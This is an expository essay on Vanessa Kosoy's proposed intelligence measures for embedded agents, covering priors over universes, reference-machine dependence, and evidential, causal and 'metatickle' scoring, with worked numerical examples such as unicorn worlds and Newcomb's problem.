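In the comments on the 2014 post, one reader worried that a very short hypothesis with t(H) = 1 might outweigh the true one forever. Kosoy answered that the agent would eliminate such hypotheses as it gathered data, and the reader admitted to having mistaken the formula for the beliefs the agent holds after it has seen the data. But the reader also gave an example in which the innate model describes a computer whose whole state is one big number. Under H, the universe is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, shifted so that the first number matches. H is far simpler than the innate model, which raises the question of how an agent would find out that H is false.

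In a world where the computer works, the agent can reject H at the second step. In the counting world, the computer's memory is meaningless from the second step on, so no working agent exists to notice anything. The measure averages over both worlds, weighted by their priors. If the counting world has most of the weight, a program's score mostly reflects a world in which the program hardly runs.

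Kosoy also replied that *t* has to be large enough for the agent to function, and that a large enough *t* suppresses every hypothesis with a small t(H), however simple. The table supports this only in part. As *t* grows, both weights shrink in proportion, and H2's lead never exceeds 1,000/64, or about 15.6. A rival that is 20 bits longer than the false hypothesis can overtake it at some *t* only if the rival agrees with the innate model about a million times as long. If the rival agrees forever, it overtakes once *t* exceeds about a million.

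If the innate model assumes that the machine always follows its rules, a large *t* also brings back some of the duality problem by favouring worlds where nothing ever breaks the machine. At t = 10,000, for example, H2 has only about a tenth of the weight it would have if its machine never failed. Kosoy called a related difficulty the "weak anvil problem". An agent whose innate model leaves no room for the machine's destruction may still discover that it is mortal, but nobody can say how its preferences will apply from then on. It might conclude, for example, that a ghost of the machine will carry on at random. She therefore recommended an innate model that allows for destruction, even though it leaves undefined what the machine would sense afterwards.

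### Where the bridging laws go

The same reader then argued that the real problem was the lack of bridging laws, the equivalent of Bensinger's bridge hypotheses. Suppose the innate model comes from classical mechanics, and each state encodes the coordinates of all particles. A quantum hypothesis describes the world by a point in an abstract space, so it never matches that format and has t(H) = 0. Its weight is therefore zero, and no evidence can raise it. The reader added that complicated bridging laws need a penalty. Otherwise one could describe the universe as the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, map those numbers to the right observations with a gigantic look-up table, and claim to have a simple theory.

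Kosoy replied that the sequence of states is the universe's projection onto the terms of the innate model, not the universe itself. A hypothesis has to output states in those terms, so its program includes both the physics and the bridge, and L(H) counts the bits of both. A look-up table with a thousand ten-bit entries would add about 10,000 bits to L(H). An agent with a classical innate model would arrive at a program that combines quantum mechanics with an account of how quantum systems come to look classical. This program would have a large t(H), because quantum mechanics reproduces the computer's classical behaviour at large scales.

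This answers both objections. It also settles how Bensinger's Cai should balance simple physics against a simple bridge, since an extra bit in either lowers the prior weight equally. However, it works only if the innate model describes the computer's registers. If the model specified the path of every particle, as in the reader's example, a quantum hypothesis would contradict it almost at once. With t = 100, a hypothesis that agrees with the model for 2 steps instead of 1,000 gets about one-fiftieth of the weight. Kosoy generally advised putting as much information about the universe into the innate model as possible, but a wrong detail can greatly reduce the weight of the true hypothesis.

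Counting the bits of the bridge also helps with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that random fluctuations briefly assemble in some very large or long-lived universes, where they might vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Kosoy argues that the best program under her measure would still not believe it was one. A hypothesis that places the agent in a particular fluctuation must include that fluctuation's address, and a 100-bit address reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^100. A mind that dissolves at once would also have a tiny t(H). She doubted that the argument about addresses was original.

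### The critical timescale

In the comments Kosoy called *t* a "god given" constant, but she had an idea about which value to choose. Everything an agent concludes depends on its hardware having worked properly while it reasoned. If *t* is very low, the agent can't trust its reasoning and so can't deduce anything. A high *t* lets it trust its reasoning long enough to learn more about the world and its own machine, and then use that knowledge to learn still more. Kosoy conjectured that there is a critical value of *t* at which this feedback becomes self-sustaining, and that a program's score changes abruptly there, as water does at its freezing point.

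Suppose that every 100 steps of reliable reasoning teach the agent enough to secure another 80. The total is 100 + 80 + 64 and so on, which never exceeds 500. If every 100 steps instead secure another 120, the total grows without limit, as it does whenever each step secures at least one more.

Kosoy suggested setting *t* to this critical value. The innate model and *t* amount to a partial update on what the programmer knows, and she wanted the smallest update that would still let the agent learn. She did not prove that a critical value exists, and her next measure did not use this prior.

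Under the 2014 formula, the score of a single fixed program cannot change abruptly with *t*. The score is a weighted average over hypotheses, and *t* enters only through the factors 1 − e^(−t(H)/t). Each factor varies smoothly with *t*, with a slope never steeper than about 0.37/t, and similar limits hold for the higher derivatives. Because the weights 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most 1, the weighted sum is smooth even over infinitely many hypotheses.

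Which program is best can still change abruptly. If program A earns 1 under H1 and 0 under H2, and B does the reverse, then A is best below t ≈ 64 and B is best above it. The top score falls from 0.86 at t = 10 to 0.5 at the crossing, where it has a sharp corner, and then rises to 0.61 at t = 100. Neither program learns anything, so a corner in the top score would not show that Kosoy's feedback had begun. Her conjecture needs a separate definition of when an agent is building on its own knowledge.

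### Does the choice of reference machine still matter?

The lengths L(H) depend on the reference machine that runs the programs. When a reader raised this in 2013, Kosoy replied that the machine's influence vanishes for the long programs in the tail of the Solomonoff distribution, and that she designed her prior to use this tail. A complex innate model excludes most short programs, so the remaining hypotheses are long. She recommended combining a detailed innate model with a very simple reference machine, preferably the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for computation.

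One machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator of fixed length. Relative weights depend on the difference in program length, so a 20-bit translator changes a weight by a factor of about a million whether the program is short or long. Two long hypotheses that fit the innate model equally well can therefore swap ranks when the machine changes. The choice of machine matters less for long programs only as a proportion of their length, since 20 bits triple the length of a 10-bit program but add just 0.2% to a 10,000-bit one.

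Kosoy's claim is better supported for prediction than for action. Leike and Hutter note that using a different machine changes the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant, so the choice hardly matters with enough data. They know of no similar theorem for AIXI's actions, and the priors they construct show that such a theorem would need further assumptions.

Their "dogmatic prior" can be built around any computable policy π. It puts weight 1/2 on an environment that sends the same percepts as the ordinary Solomonoff mixture while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. It puts weight ε/2 on the ordinary mixture. With ε = 0.01, these are about 99% and 1% of the total weight. Deviating then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so if following π has an expected value of 0.05, AIXI follows π even if another policy would earn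 0.9 in the ordinary mixture. AIXI never discovers the mistake, because the two environments look identical to an agent that follows π.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal Turing machine that brings its Legg-Hutter score as close as one likes to the top. AIXI built for one machine can score almost 0 on a measure that uses another.

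An innate model does not exclude worlds like these, because the agent's hardware can work perfectly while something outside the agent punishes it. Kosoy later gave her own example, in which creatures called Snarks produce a huge amount of utility whenever they see a robot whose code is all zeros, and eat any robot with different code. If the reference machine makes the Snark universe probable enough, the string of zeros becomes the most intelligent program. A detailed innate model could rule out Snarks that appear during the period it covers, but not those that arrive later.

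One could limit the bias by requiring short translators in both directions between the reference machine and some standard machine. Both directions matter because, for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the rigged one. The translator in the other direction is longer, since it has to describe π. But as Leike and Hutter point out, someone still has to choose the standard machine. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural one. He treated machines that simulate one another as a random process and looked for its long-run distribution, which turned out not to exist. Kosoy argues more modestly for the lambda calculus, on the grounds that a simple machine should bring the prior closer to Occam's razor if our intuitive sense of simplicity is roughly right.

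## Should the measure condition on the agent's program or insert it?

After choosing a prior over universes, Kosoy still had to decide how to score a program inside one of them. Legg and Hutter could pair any policy with any environment. In Kosoy's set-up, a universe's history determines what the machine's memory holds at each step, and most universes never contain the program we want to score. In 2013 she proposed two measures to deal with this. The evidential measure keeps only the universes that contain the program, while the causal measure inserts the program into all of them.

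### The program as a decision

Kosoy treats the agent as a property q(υ_t) of the universe's state at step *t*, such as the contents of one block of a computer's memory. A program Q is one possible value of that property, and she regards the choice of Q as a decision. The decision-maker may be a programmer who enters code into a robot or, in a looser sense, natural evolution, which "decides" on human DNA. The score of Q is the quality of that decision, so each decision theory gives its own intelligence measure.

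*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game that shows why it helps to choose between programs rather than actions. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can easily take one, for a reward of 1. It can also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very long calculation, and the prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Legg and Hutter's framework can't represent this game, because the reward depends on how the agent computes its action. We can represent it if we score programs stored in a physical machine. A program that cracks the box by brute force overheats and gets 0, and one that takes a single prize gets 1. If the hardware allows a cooler way to do the calculation, a program that uses it gets 10.

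As before, the formulas are a reconstruction from Kosoy's description:

- Evidential measure: I_E(Q) = E[U | q(υ_t) = Q]
- Causal measure: I_C(Q) = E[U | do(q(υ_t) := Q)]

Both expectations use the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, and U is the utility of the universe's whole history.

To estimate the evidential score, we would draw many universes from this distribution, run each one to step *t*, discard those whose memory block does not hold Q, and average the utility of the rest. To estimate the causal score, we would overwrite the block with Q in every universe at step *t*, which Kosoy calls a "divine intervention". We would then let the runs continue and average the utility of all the universes.

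The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use it to compare the two rules when a hidden state *s* influences both the agent's action *a* and the outcome *e*:

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

In Kosoy's case, *s* is the universe's laws and its history before step *t*, and *a* is the program. The formulas differ only in how they weight *s*. Conditioning weights each universe by its probability given that it contains Q, while intervention uses the prior probability, because the do-operator deletes the factor for how likely the universe is to produce Q. The two scores therefore agree whenever every universe is equally likely to produce Q.

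### Pink unicorns

Kosoy objects that the evidential measure may give a program a high score even though the program achieves little itself. For example, pink unicorns might yield very high utility, and the program might be very likely to exist in universes that contain them, perhaps because the unicorns are obsessed with it.

Kosoy gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. World A has a prior probability of 0.99 and almost always produces Q1, a capable program. World B, which has the unicorns, has a prior probability of 0.01 and almost always produces Q2, an inert one.

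| | Q1 | Q2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that A produces it | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Chance that B produces it | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Utility in A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Utility in B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Evidential score | 0.600 | 0.828 |
| Causal score | 0.603 | 0.108 |

The probability of being in A with Q2 is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and the probability of being in B with Q2 is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999. Finding Q2 therefore raises the probability of B from 1% to about 91%, and the evidential score is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1 ≈ 0.828. The causal measure leaves the probability of B at 1%, so the causal score is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108.

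Q1 does better than Q2 in A and equally well in B, so replacing Q1 with Q2 would not help in either world. The causal measure can never rank Q2 higher in such a case, because it gives the worlds the same weights for both programs. The evidential measure can, even if B's prior is below 1%. With a prior of one in 500, Q2 would still score about 0.63. A hardly ever produces Q2, so B can account for most of the cases in which Q2 exists, even though B is rare. The evidential measure is therefore least reliable for programs that ordinary worlds seldom produce.

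Everitt and colleagues discuss a problem with the same structure, in which a parasite makes its hosts unwell and attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but infected people are more likely to do it, so petting is evidence of infection. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends not petting the kitten, while causal decision theory recommends petting it because petting does not cause the infection.

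An evidentialist can reply that if an act is more likely under some hidden states than others, it is evidence about them, regardless of which causes which. This is correct as a claim about belief: someone who finds Q2 in the machine's memory should put the probability of unicorns at 91% and expect a utility of 0.828. But that expected utility is a forecast of how well things are going in that universe. It does not measure how much Q2 contributes, which is what an intelligence measure should capture.

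### What inserting the program costs

The causal measure avoids the unicorns but works poorly on Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the boxes before step *t*. Suppose the closed box is worth 0.9 when full and the open box is worth 0.05. Half of all universes would produce a program that takes only the closed box, the other half would produce one that takes both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The evidential scores are 0.891 for the one-boxer and 0.059 for the two-boxer. Under the causal measure, the closed box is full half the time whichever program we insert, so the one-boxer scores 0.45 and the two-boxer 0.50. The program that scores best on this measure takes both boxes even if it knows that the predictor foresaw its choice.

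If the predictor fills the boxes after step *t*, it can examine the inserted program, and the causal scores also become 0.891 and 0.059. The ranking therefore depends on *t*, which Kosoy introduced to represent the amount of evidence for the innate model. That role doesn't make *t* the right cutoff for deciding which predictions should affect the score.

Not everyone would count this as a fault. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. They also give everyday examples of predictors, such as employers who judge whether employees will be trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend.

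Kosoy was more concerned about another drawback, which she called a severe mental disability. An agent that is optimal under the causal measure can't infer anything about the universe from its own makeup, because the intervention would have given it the same makeup in any universe.

Suppose a robot has to prepare for either the sea or the desert before its first observation, and earns 1 if it prepares for the right one and 0 otherwise. The prior probability is 0.4 for the sea world and 0.6 for the desert world. Designers in the sea world put a sonar driver in 99% of their programs, and designers in the desert world put one in 1%. In both worlds, half of the programs with a sonar driver prepare for the sea and half for the desert. The probability of the sea world given a sonar driver is 0.396 / 0.402 ≈ 0.985. Under the evidential measure, a program with a sonar driver therefore scores 0.985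 if it prepares for the sea and 0.015 if it prepares for the desert. Under the causal measure, the same program scores 0.4 for the sea and 0.6 for the desert, so it does better by preparing for the desert.

The robot can still learn from anything it observes later, including records of its own design. The intervention at step *t* leaves the earlier history intact, so a blueprint in a drawer would show which program that history had produced. If the blueprint matches the robot's own code, the probability of the sea world rises to 0.985, as under the evidential measure. The robot can learn from a copy of its design but not from the design itself, even though both contain the same information, only because the measure assumes that the robot's program was inserted.

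In most cases the blueprint would not match. In the unicorn example, only 1.1% of histories would have produced Q2, and the causal measure inserts it into the other 98.9%. To score well on this measure, a program has to perform well mainly in universes that would not have produced it. Soares thinks it would be strange to score an algorithm against all computable environments, since almost none of them contain it. He considers counting only those that do, but notes that it has been hard to define when an environment "embeds" an algorithm. The evidential measure uses a crude definition: a universe embeds Q if the chosen memory block holds exactly Q's bits at step *t*.

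The causal measure therefore removes only part of the duality problem. An anvil can destroy the agent after step *t*, but the agent is still inserted from outside the world. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each world's weight does not depend on the agent.

It is also unclear what would happen after an insertion. Soares asks what it means, in a deterministic world, to say what "would happen" if the part labelled "agent" output something it doesn't in fact output. The same problem arises when we ask what would happen if a memory block held something else. For example, one world-program might print 0 at every step, while another prints 0 once and then keeps copying the previous symbol. Both produce an endless row of zeros. If we overwrite one symbol with a 1, the first program goes back to printing 0, but the second prints 1 forever.

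Everitt and colleagues point out that the do-operator is defined only for a given causal graph, which shows what influences what. Kosoy's hypotheses can supply one, because each is a program that calculates the probabilities of the next state from the earlier states. But the causal score then depends on how a hypothesis generates its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves. Conditioning avoids this difficulty because it requires only that Q have some chance of existing, which holds unless the innate model rules out Q.

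### What can an agent learn from its own design?

Orseau and Ring had already asked which environments would most probably have generated the bits of a given agent, though they did not try to answer. The question does not arise in the traditional framework, which assumes that the agent exists from the first step. Since the environment computes everything an embedded program does, they conclude that any genuine choice lies with the programmers, or with whatever other process wrote the initial program. But the programmers are part of the environment too, and the causal measure treats their choice as if nothing in the environment had caused it.

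An agent can rule out some worlds from the fact that it exists. *Naturalized Induction* gives an example with five equally likely world models. Two contain no agents, and in a third, no agent makes the observation that this agent has just made. The agent can discard all three and give the remaining two a probability of one half each.

The details of an agent's design provide more evidence. *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011) explains that people have eyebrows because eyebrows keep rain and sweat out of the eyes. A creature that finds it has eyebrows can therefore infer that rain or sweat troubled its ancestors, though its own surroundings may be different. As a commenter on the post notes, evolution has no foresight and produces the descendants of whatever reproduced.

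Such inferences depend on which physical objects count as the agent. Another example in *Naturalized Induction* has two possible worlds, each with an agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button yields 1 unit of utility in the first world and −50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second also counts as you, both worlds remain possible, and at even odds pressing has an expected utility of −24.5. If that agent is merely similar to you, your existence rules out the second world, and pressing has a utility of 1. Under Kosoy's property *q*, only an exact match of bits counts as the agent. The drawback is that adding one idle line to a program makes it a different agent, which may have different evidence about the world.

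*You're in Newcomb's Box* considers whether an agent has a reason to behave as its maker expected. In its example, the god Prometheus creates only people who he predicts will take just one of two boxes, although each box contains $100. The post argues that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should do so here too. By the same reasoning, people should try to have as many children as possible, since evolution "created" them to reproduce. The author finds this conclusion repugnant and asks readers to refute the argument. Several reply that a person who faces the boxes already exists, and that taking both cannot change this.

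The evidential measure gives the same answer as these readers. It takes the existence of Q as given, so it scores a program that takes both boxes as getting $200, however rarely Prometheus creates such programs. The evidential and causal measures differ only if whatever determined the agent's design is correlated with something else that affects utility, such as the contents of a box.

*Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein, 2017) describes a case of this kind. A being called Omega tosses a coin before creating you. If it lands heads, Omega designs you to take only the closed box and puts a million dollars in it. If it lands tails, Omega designs you to take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty. If we treat each design as a program, the evidential scores are $1,000,000 for the one-boxer and $1,000 for the two-boxer. The causal scores are $500,000 and $501,000, respectively.

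Treutlein argues that taking one box is correct because you learn by doing so that the coin landed heads. A commenter objects with a story about three teachers of rival decision theories, each of whom raises one child from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. Whatever the children are taught, one of each pair takes one box and becomes a millionaire, and the other does not, so the commenter concludes that the theories deserve no credit. Treutlein answers that if the teachers really changed how the children decide, the correlation with the coin would disappear. *No, EDT did not get it right all along* defends the opposite view, and a participant in its discussion remarks that people's intuitions about decision theory differ widely even after much thought and reading.

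Treutlein concedes that the case doesn't really look like a decision problem from the outside, because an observer just sees Omega forcing the agent to choose one way or the other. For an intelligence measure, this concession matters more than his argument, which is about what the agent should infer from the inside. The recent paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also allows this kind of inference, since its agent uses its own actions as well as its percepts to revise its beliefs about which universe it inhabits.

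But an intelligence measure scores the agent from the outside. We can accept that an agent should treat its design as evidence about the coin and still not give it credit for how the coin landed. The evidential measure cannot separate the two, because it uses the probability of each universe given Q for both. With these probabilities, the sonar-equipped robot gets credit for preparing for the sea, but Q2 also gets credit for the unicorns.

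### Is the innate model too thin?

Kosoy argued that the rise in the unicorns' probability is unjustified because the programmer knows that the program did not come from unicorns. On this view, the measure is right to condition on Q but leaves out something the programmer knows, so the problem may be that the innate model has too little detail.

One could add details that make unicorns less likely. If they reduce the prior probability of B from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the evidential score of Q2 falls to 0.5, below Q1's 0.6. But if A produces Q2 only once in a million cases, the prior of B has to be below about one in 600,000 before Q1 scores higher. Ordinary worlds will always be even less likely to produce some other program, so making strange worlds improbable cannot fix every comparison.

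Adding details about the programmer in A can even make the problem worse. Q2 is such strong evidence for unicorns because the programmer in A is so reliable. If that programmer chose between Q1 and Q2 by tossing a coin, finding Q2 would be unremarkable, and its evidential score would be only about 0.116. An innate model that described a still more competent programmer would make Q2 even stronger evidence for unicorns.

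The innate model needs an account of the program's origin that holds in both worlds. Suppose it specifies that the same programmer writes the code whether or not unicorns exist, and produces Q2 with probability 0.001 in either case. Finding Q2 is then no evidence for unicorns, and Q2's evidential score drops to 0.108, the same as its causal score. The sonar-equipped robot could still learn from its design, since a programmer who knows about the sea will write different code from one who knows only the desert. The unicorn case is therefore an objection only to conditioning with a model that omits where programs come from.

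Kosoy thought it impractical to include a model of the programmer in the innate model. She instead proposed adding a generic process that selects for intelligence.

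## Does modelling the process that selected the agent repair the evidential measure?

Kosoy named her April 2013 proposal the metatickle measure, after a defence of evidential decision theory. She had come across the term in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) but could not check the original papers because they were behind a paywall.

### Tickles and metatickles

Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, although gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew, but an evidential agent may refuse because chewing is evidence of the gene, just as it declines to pet the kitten in the previous section. According to the tickle defence, the agent can already feel a craving for gum, the "tickle",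 which is as much evidence of the gene as chewing would be, so chewing adds no further evidence.

Some agents can't detect such a craving. Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, extended the tickle defence to cover them. A metatickle is a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. If a hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires, an agent that knows them learns nothing more about the cause from its act. An agent with poor self-knowledge can make a tentative decision, treat that decision as evidence, reconsider, and repeat until nothing changes. Yudkowsky points out that this process may never end, and adds that Eells took it to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

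*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent keeps shifting towards whichever act currently looks better, and the act becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box as the agent grows surer of its choice. Depending on where it starts, the agent either becomes certain to take both boxes or gets stuck in indecision, leaning towards taking only one. Huttegger repairs the model by letting the evidence keep weakening even when the two acts look equally good, and the agent then always ends up taking both. This repair fails if the predictor knows something about the agent's choices that the agent can't discover by deliberating.

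Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives a case in which reconsidering makes things worse. A cinema-goer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. The cinema flashes a subliminal message only when there is popcorn, and the cinema-goer expects to go and buy some only if influenced by that message. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn, so evidential decision theory recommends going. Each time the cinema-goer reconsiders, the intention to go counts as further evidence of popcorn, which reinforces the mistake.

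Kosoy thought the idea suited intelligence measures better than decision theory. Someone who scores a program can know that a selection process produced it, whatever the program knows about itself. This avoids David Lewis's objection, quoted by Huttegger, that the defence works only for agents with full self-knowledge.

### A measure that appears in its own definition

The metatickle measure gives a universe more weight if it tends to produce intelligent programs. Let P(R) be the quasi-Solomonoff probability that the universe runs on the world-program R. The new weight of R, and the score of an agent program Q, are then

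M(R) = P(R) · E_R[e^(β·I(q(υ_t)))] / Z

I(Q) = E_M[U | q(υ_t) = Q]

Here E_R is an average over what might happen in universe R, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. The constant β represents the power of the selection process. Surviving copies of Kosoy's post lack both formulas. Her description in words determines the second, but the exponential in the first is only a likely reading of that description.

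At β = 0, every universe keeps its prior weight, which gives the evidential measure. At β = 20, a universe that always produces a program scoring 0.6 has its weight multiplied by e^12, or about 163,000, before the division by Z. The factor for a universe that always produces a program scoring 0.1 is e^2, or about 7.4.

The factor has to apply to whole universes. If we weighted each history by its program's score instead, all histories containing Q would get the same factor, and conditioning on Q would cancel it, leaving the evidential measure unchanged. The new measure can discount unicorns only by comparing what different universes usually produce.

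The definition is circular because the weights and the scores depend on each other. Kosoy suggested looking for a fixed-point theorem and acknowledged that she had not proved that a consistent set of scores exists or is unique. Existence is easier to prove. If there are finitely many candidate programs, each with some chance of arising, recalculating the scores continuously maps one list of numbers between 0 and 1 to another. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one list stays the same when recalculated.

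### Three answers to the unicorn problem

Uniqueness fails in the two-world example from the previous section, where ordinary world A nearly always produces the capable program Q1 and unicorn world B nearly always produces the inert program Q2. Kosoy did not work out any examples, so the figures below are a new calculation from the formulas above.

| β | Score of Q1 | Score of Q2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
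| 0 | 0.600 | 0.828 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.896 |
| 20, first solution | 0.600 | 0.108 |
| 20, second solution | 0.600 | 0.478 |
| 20, third solution | 0.601 | 0.900 |

Weak selection makes the problem worse, raising Q2's score from 0.828 to 0.896 as β goes from 0 to 10. At β = 20 there are three solutions, and the one Kosoy wanted gives Q2 a score of 0.108. In that solution, world A usually produces a program that scores 0.6 and world B one that scores 0.108, so B's weight drops from 1% to about 0.001%. If Q2 appears, it is almost certainly the result of a rare error by the programmer in A, and its score matches the causal one.

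The same reasoning also supports a score of 0.900 for Q2. At that score, Q2 counts as the most intelligent program, and B produces it 999 times in 1,000, so B looks like an excellent optimiser by the measure's own standard. B's weight rises to 74%, which makes it nearly certain that Q2 comes from the world with unicorns, and this justifies the high score. Reading the missing formula as e^(β·E_R[I]), with the average inside the exponent, also gives two such solutions, with Q2 at 0.100 and 0.900.

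The solution at 0.478 is unstable. If we start with a lower score for Q2 and keep recalculating, we end up at 0.108, and if we start higher, we end up at 0.900. Starting from the evidential score of 0.828 therefore leads to 0.900, much as the intention to go for popcorn confirms itself. Raising β gradually from zero also leads to 0.900. To reach the intended answer of 0.108, we have to start from a low score for Q2, such as its causal score, but the new measure was supposed to replace the causal one.

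Kosoy expected the unicorn effect to disappear as β goes to infinity. She argued that a highly intelligent program is complicated, so any account of its origin without a real optimisation process would be very complex and have little weight. This is convincing for a program of, say, 10,000 bits that only a long search could find, because a unicorn world that produced it without searching would have to contain those bits in its own description. But Q2 does nothing and might be only a few bits long. The argument also assumes we already know which programs are intelligent, which is what the measure is supposed to determine.

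In the example, the solution that favours Q2 remains however large β becomes. It disappears only if B is less than about one 600,000th as probable as A, which means B's description is roughly 20 bits longer. Under the plain evidential measure, Q1 overtakes Q2 once B is less than about one 600th as probable as A. So in this solution, strong selection lets unicorns distort the ranking even when they are a thousand times less probable than they could be under the plain measure.

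### Newcomb's problem before and after the agent exists

Kosoy conceded that her measure favours taking both boxes if the predictor acts before the program exists. Since the predictor can't read the program, it works out what the selection process will probably produce, and fills the closed box if it expects a program that takes only that box.

The box values are the same as in the previous section. If the process selects two-boxers, the closed box is empty, and a one-boxer that arose by chance would get 0, while a two-boxer gets 0.05. If the process selects one-boxers, the closed box is full, and a two-boxer that arose by chance would get 0.95, while a one-boxer gets 0.9. The two-boxer does better in both cases, so a process that selects the highest-scoring program must select two-boxers. If the predictor acts after step *t*, the one-boxer ranks first, as it did under the causal measure.

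Kosoy defended the first result by arguing that the process selects for intelligence, not utility. She compared it to philosophy students who would rather win an argument than win money. If a predictor paid unintelligent programs, she argued, nobody would find it paradoxical that intelligent ones ended up poorer. The usual reply to two-boxers is that the predictor responds only to the final decision. Kosoy argued that this reply does not apply here because, for the selection process, the program is the final decision.

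This explains why the process behaves as it does, but it is a weak defence of the measure. The score is an expected utility, and a designer who builds the highest-scoring program presumably wants that utility. The designer can get 0.9 if the predictor expects them to build a one-boxer, but gets 0.05 by following the measure. The programs in Kosoy's comparison are unintelligent by some standard other than the payment, whereas here the score is the only standard.

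Her conclusion also assumes that every universe contains the same selection process, but the formula, at least as reconstructed here, compares universes whose selection processes may differ. Suppose half of the universes produce a one-boxer 99% of the time, the other half produce a two-boxer 99% of the time, and the predictor fills the box only in universes that usually produce one-boxers. At β = 20 there is only one solution, which gives the one-boxer 0.90 and the two-boxer 0.49. A one-boxer probably comes from a universe where the box is full, so the measure still treats the program as evidence about the box. With a large β, a two-boxer can rank first once the universes that usually produce one-boxers are less than about a seventeenth as probable as the others.

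Kosoy preferred her measure to the causal one because it lets an agent learn about the universe from its own makeup. That advantage also depends on the solution. Suppose that, in the previous section's example of the sonar-equipped robot, programs without a sonar driver are also split evenly between preparing for the sea and for the desert. At β = 20, one solution gives the robot a score of 0.98 for preparing for the sea, close to the evidential score. Another gives it 0.41 for the sea and 0.59 for the desert, close to the causal scores. In the second solution, desert universes have over 99% of the weight, so the sonar driver is more likely to have arisen by chance than to indicate a sea.

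### Several agents

Kosoy extended the measure to worlds with several agents, an idea she had already raised in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, her earlier post. Agent *k* has its own program Q_k, stored in its own part of the universe, and its own utility function U_k. The formulas are missing here too, but the natural reading gives each agent a score that depends on everyone's programs:

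I_k(Q_1, …, Q_N) = E_M[U_k | the universe contains Q_1, …, Q_N]

A universe's weight is then P(R) multiplied by the average of e^(β_1·I_1 + … + β_N·I_N) and divided by Z. The scores define a game in which each agent's move is a program. Kosoy suggested studying the game's Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of programs in which no agent would score higher by switching programs while the others kept theirs.

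It is harder to take the limit of perfect selection with several agents, because the result can depend on which agent's β grows faster. Suppose two universes are initially equally probable. One always produces a pair of programs with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other a pair with scores of 0.3 and 0.7. If both agents' constants equal β, the exponents are 1.1β and 1.0β, so the first universe dominates as β grows. If the second agent's constant is instead 2β, the exponents are 1.3β and 1.7β, so the second universe dominates.

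### Inferring what an agent wants

The measure starts from a utility function and finds the programs that serve it well. Kosoy proposed running it in reverse to find a utility function that would be "friendly" to a particular person, Alice. Each candidate utility function starts with a Solomonoff-type weight, so shorter ones are more probable. We then use Bayes' rule to update the weights according to how likely a selection process of power β, working towards each function, would be to produce Alice. The resulting utility function is the average of all the candidates under the updated weights. Kosoy noted that this average might not converge, and suggested limiting the candidates to functions with values between 0 and 1.

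At β = 0 every candidate predicts Alice equally well, so her existence is no evidence of what she wants. If β is very large, the method treats her mistakes as things she wanted. Kosoy rejected an infinite β because people are not optimal for their own deepest values, and suggested putting a Solomonoff-type prior on β as well.

A harder problem is that the process that selected Alice may have favoured something other than her goals. Natural selection favoured bodies and brains that left descendants. Suppose a 100-bit utility function counts descendants, while a 105-bit one describes what Alice cares about and makes her design ten times as likely as the shorter one does. The shorter function starts with 32 times the weight of the longer one. Taking her design into account reduces the odds to 32 to 10, which still gives the shorter function 76% of the weight in the average. A machine that pursued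 this average would mostly work to increase the number of Alice's descendants, whether or not she wanted any.

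## Can the measure avoid updating on the agent's program?

If the measure conditions on the agent's program, it can credit the program for things the program didn't cause, such as the existence of unicorns. If it instead inserts the program by intervention, it removes the link between the program and any predictor that has already acted. Updateless decision theory, in which the choice of a program is evaluated by its logical consequences, could avoid both problems.

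This is hard to apply in Kosoy's set-up, because a hypothesis about the universe is a program that determines which agent program ends up in the machine's memory. Someone who knew all the consequences of the hypothesis could not sensibly ask what would follow if the memory held a different program. An updateless measure therefore needs an evaluator who knows the universe's program but has not yet worked out its output. Such an evaluator has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they know but that they have not yet computed or proved.

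Kosoy tried three ways to keep the measure from updating on the agent's program. In 2013 she limited the evaluator's running time, and in February 2014 she limited the length of its proofs. In March 2014 she moved the choice of program into a separate, imaginary universe.

### Two predictors with limited time

In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a universe consists of a world-program R and a list η of random numbers that settle chance events. If R gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, for example, the coin lands heads when the next number is below 0.5. Together, R and η fix the whole history, including the agent's program q(υ_t) and the utility U.

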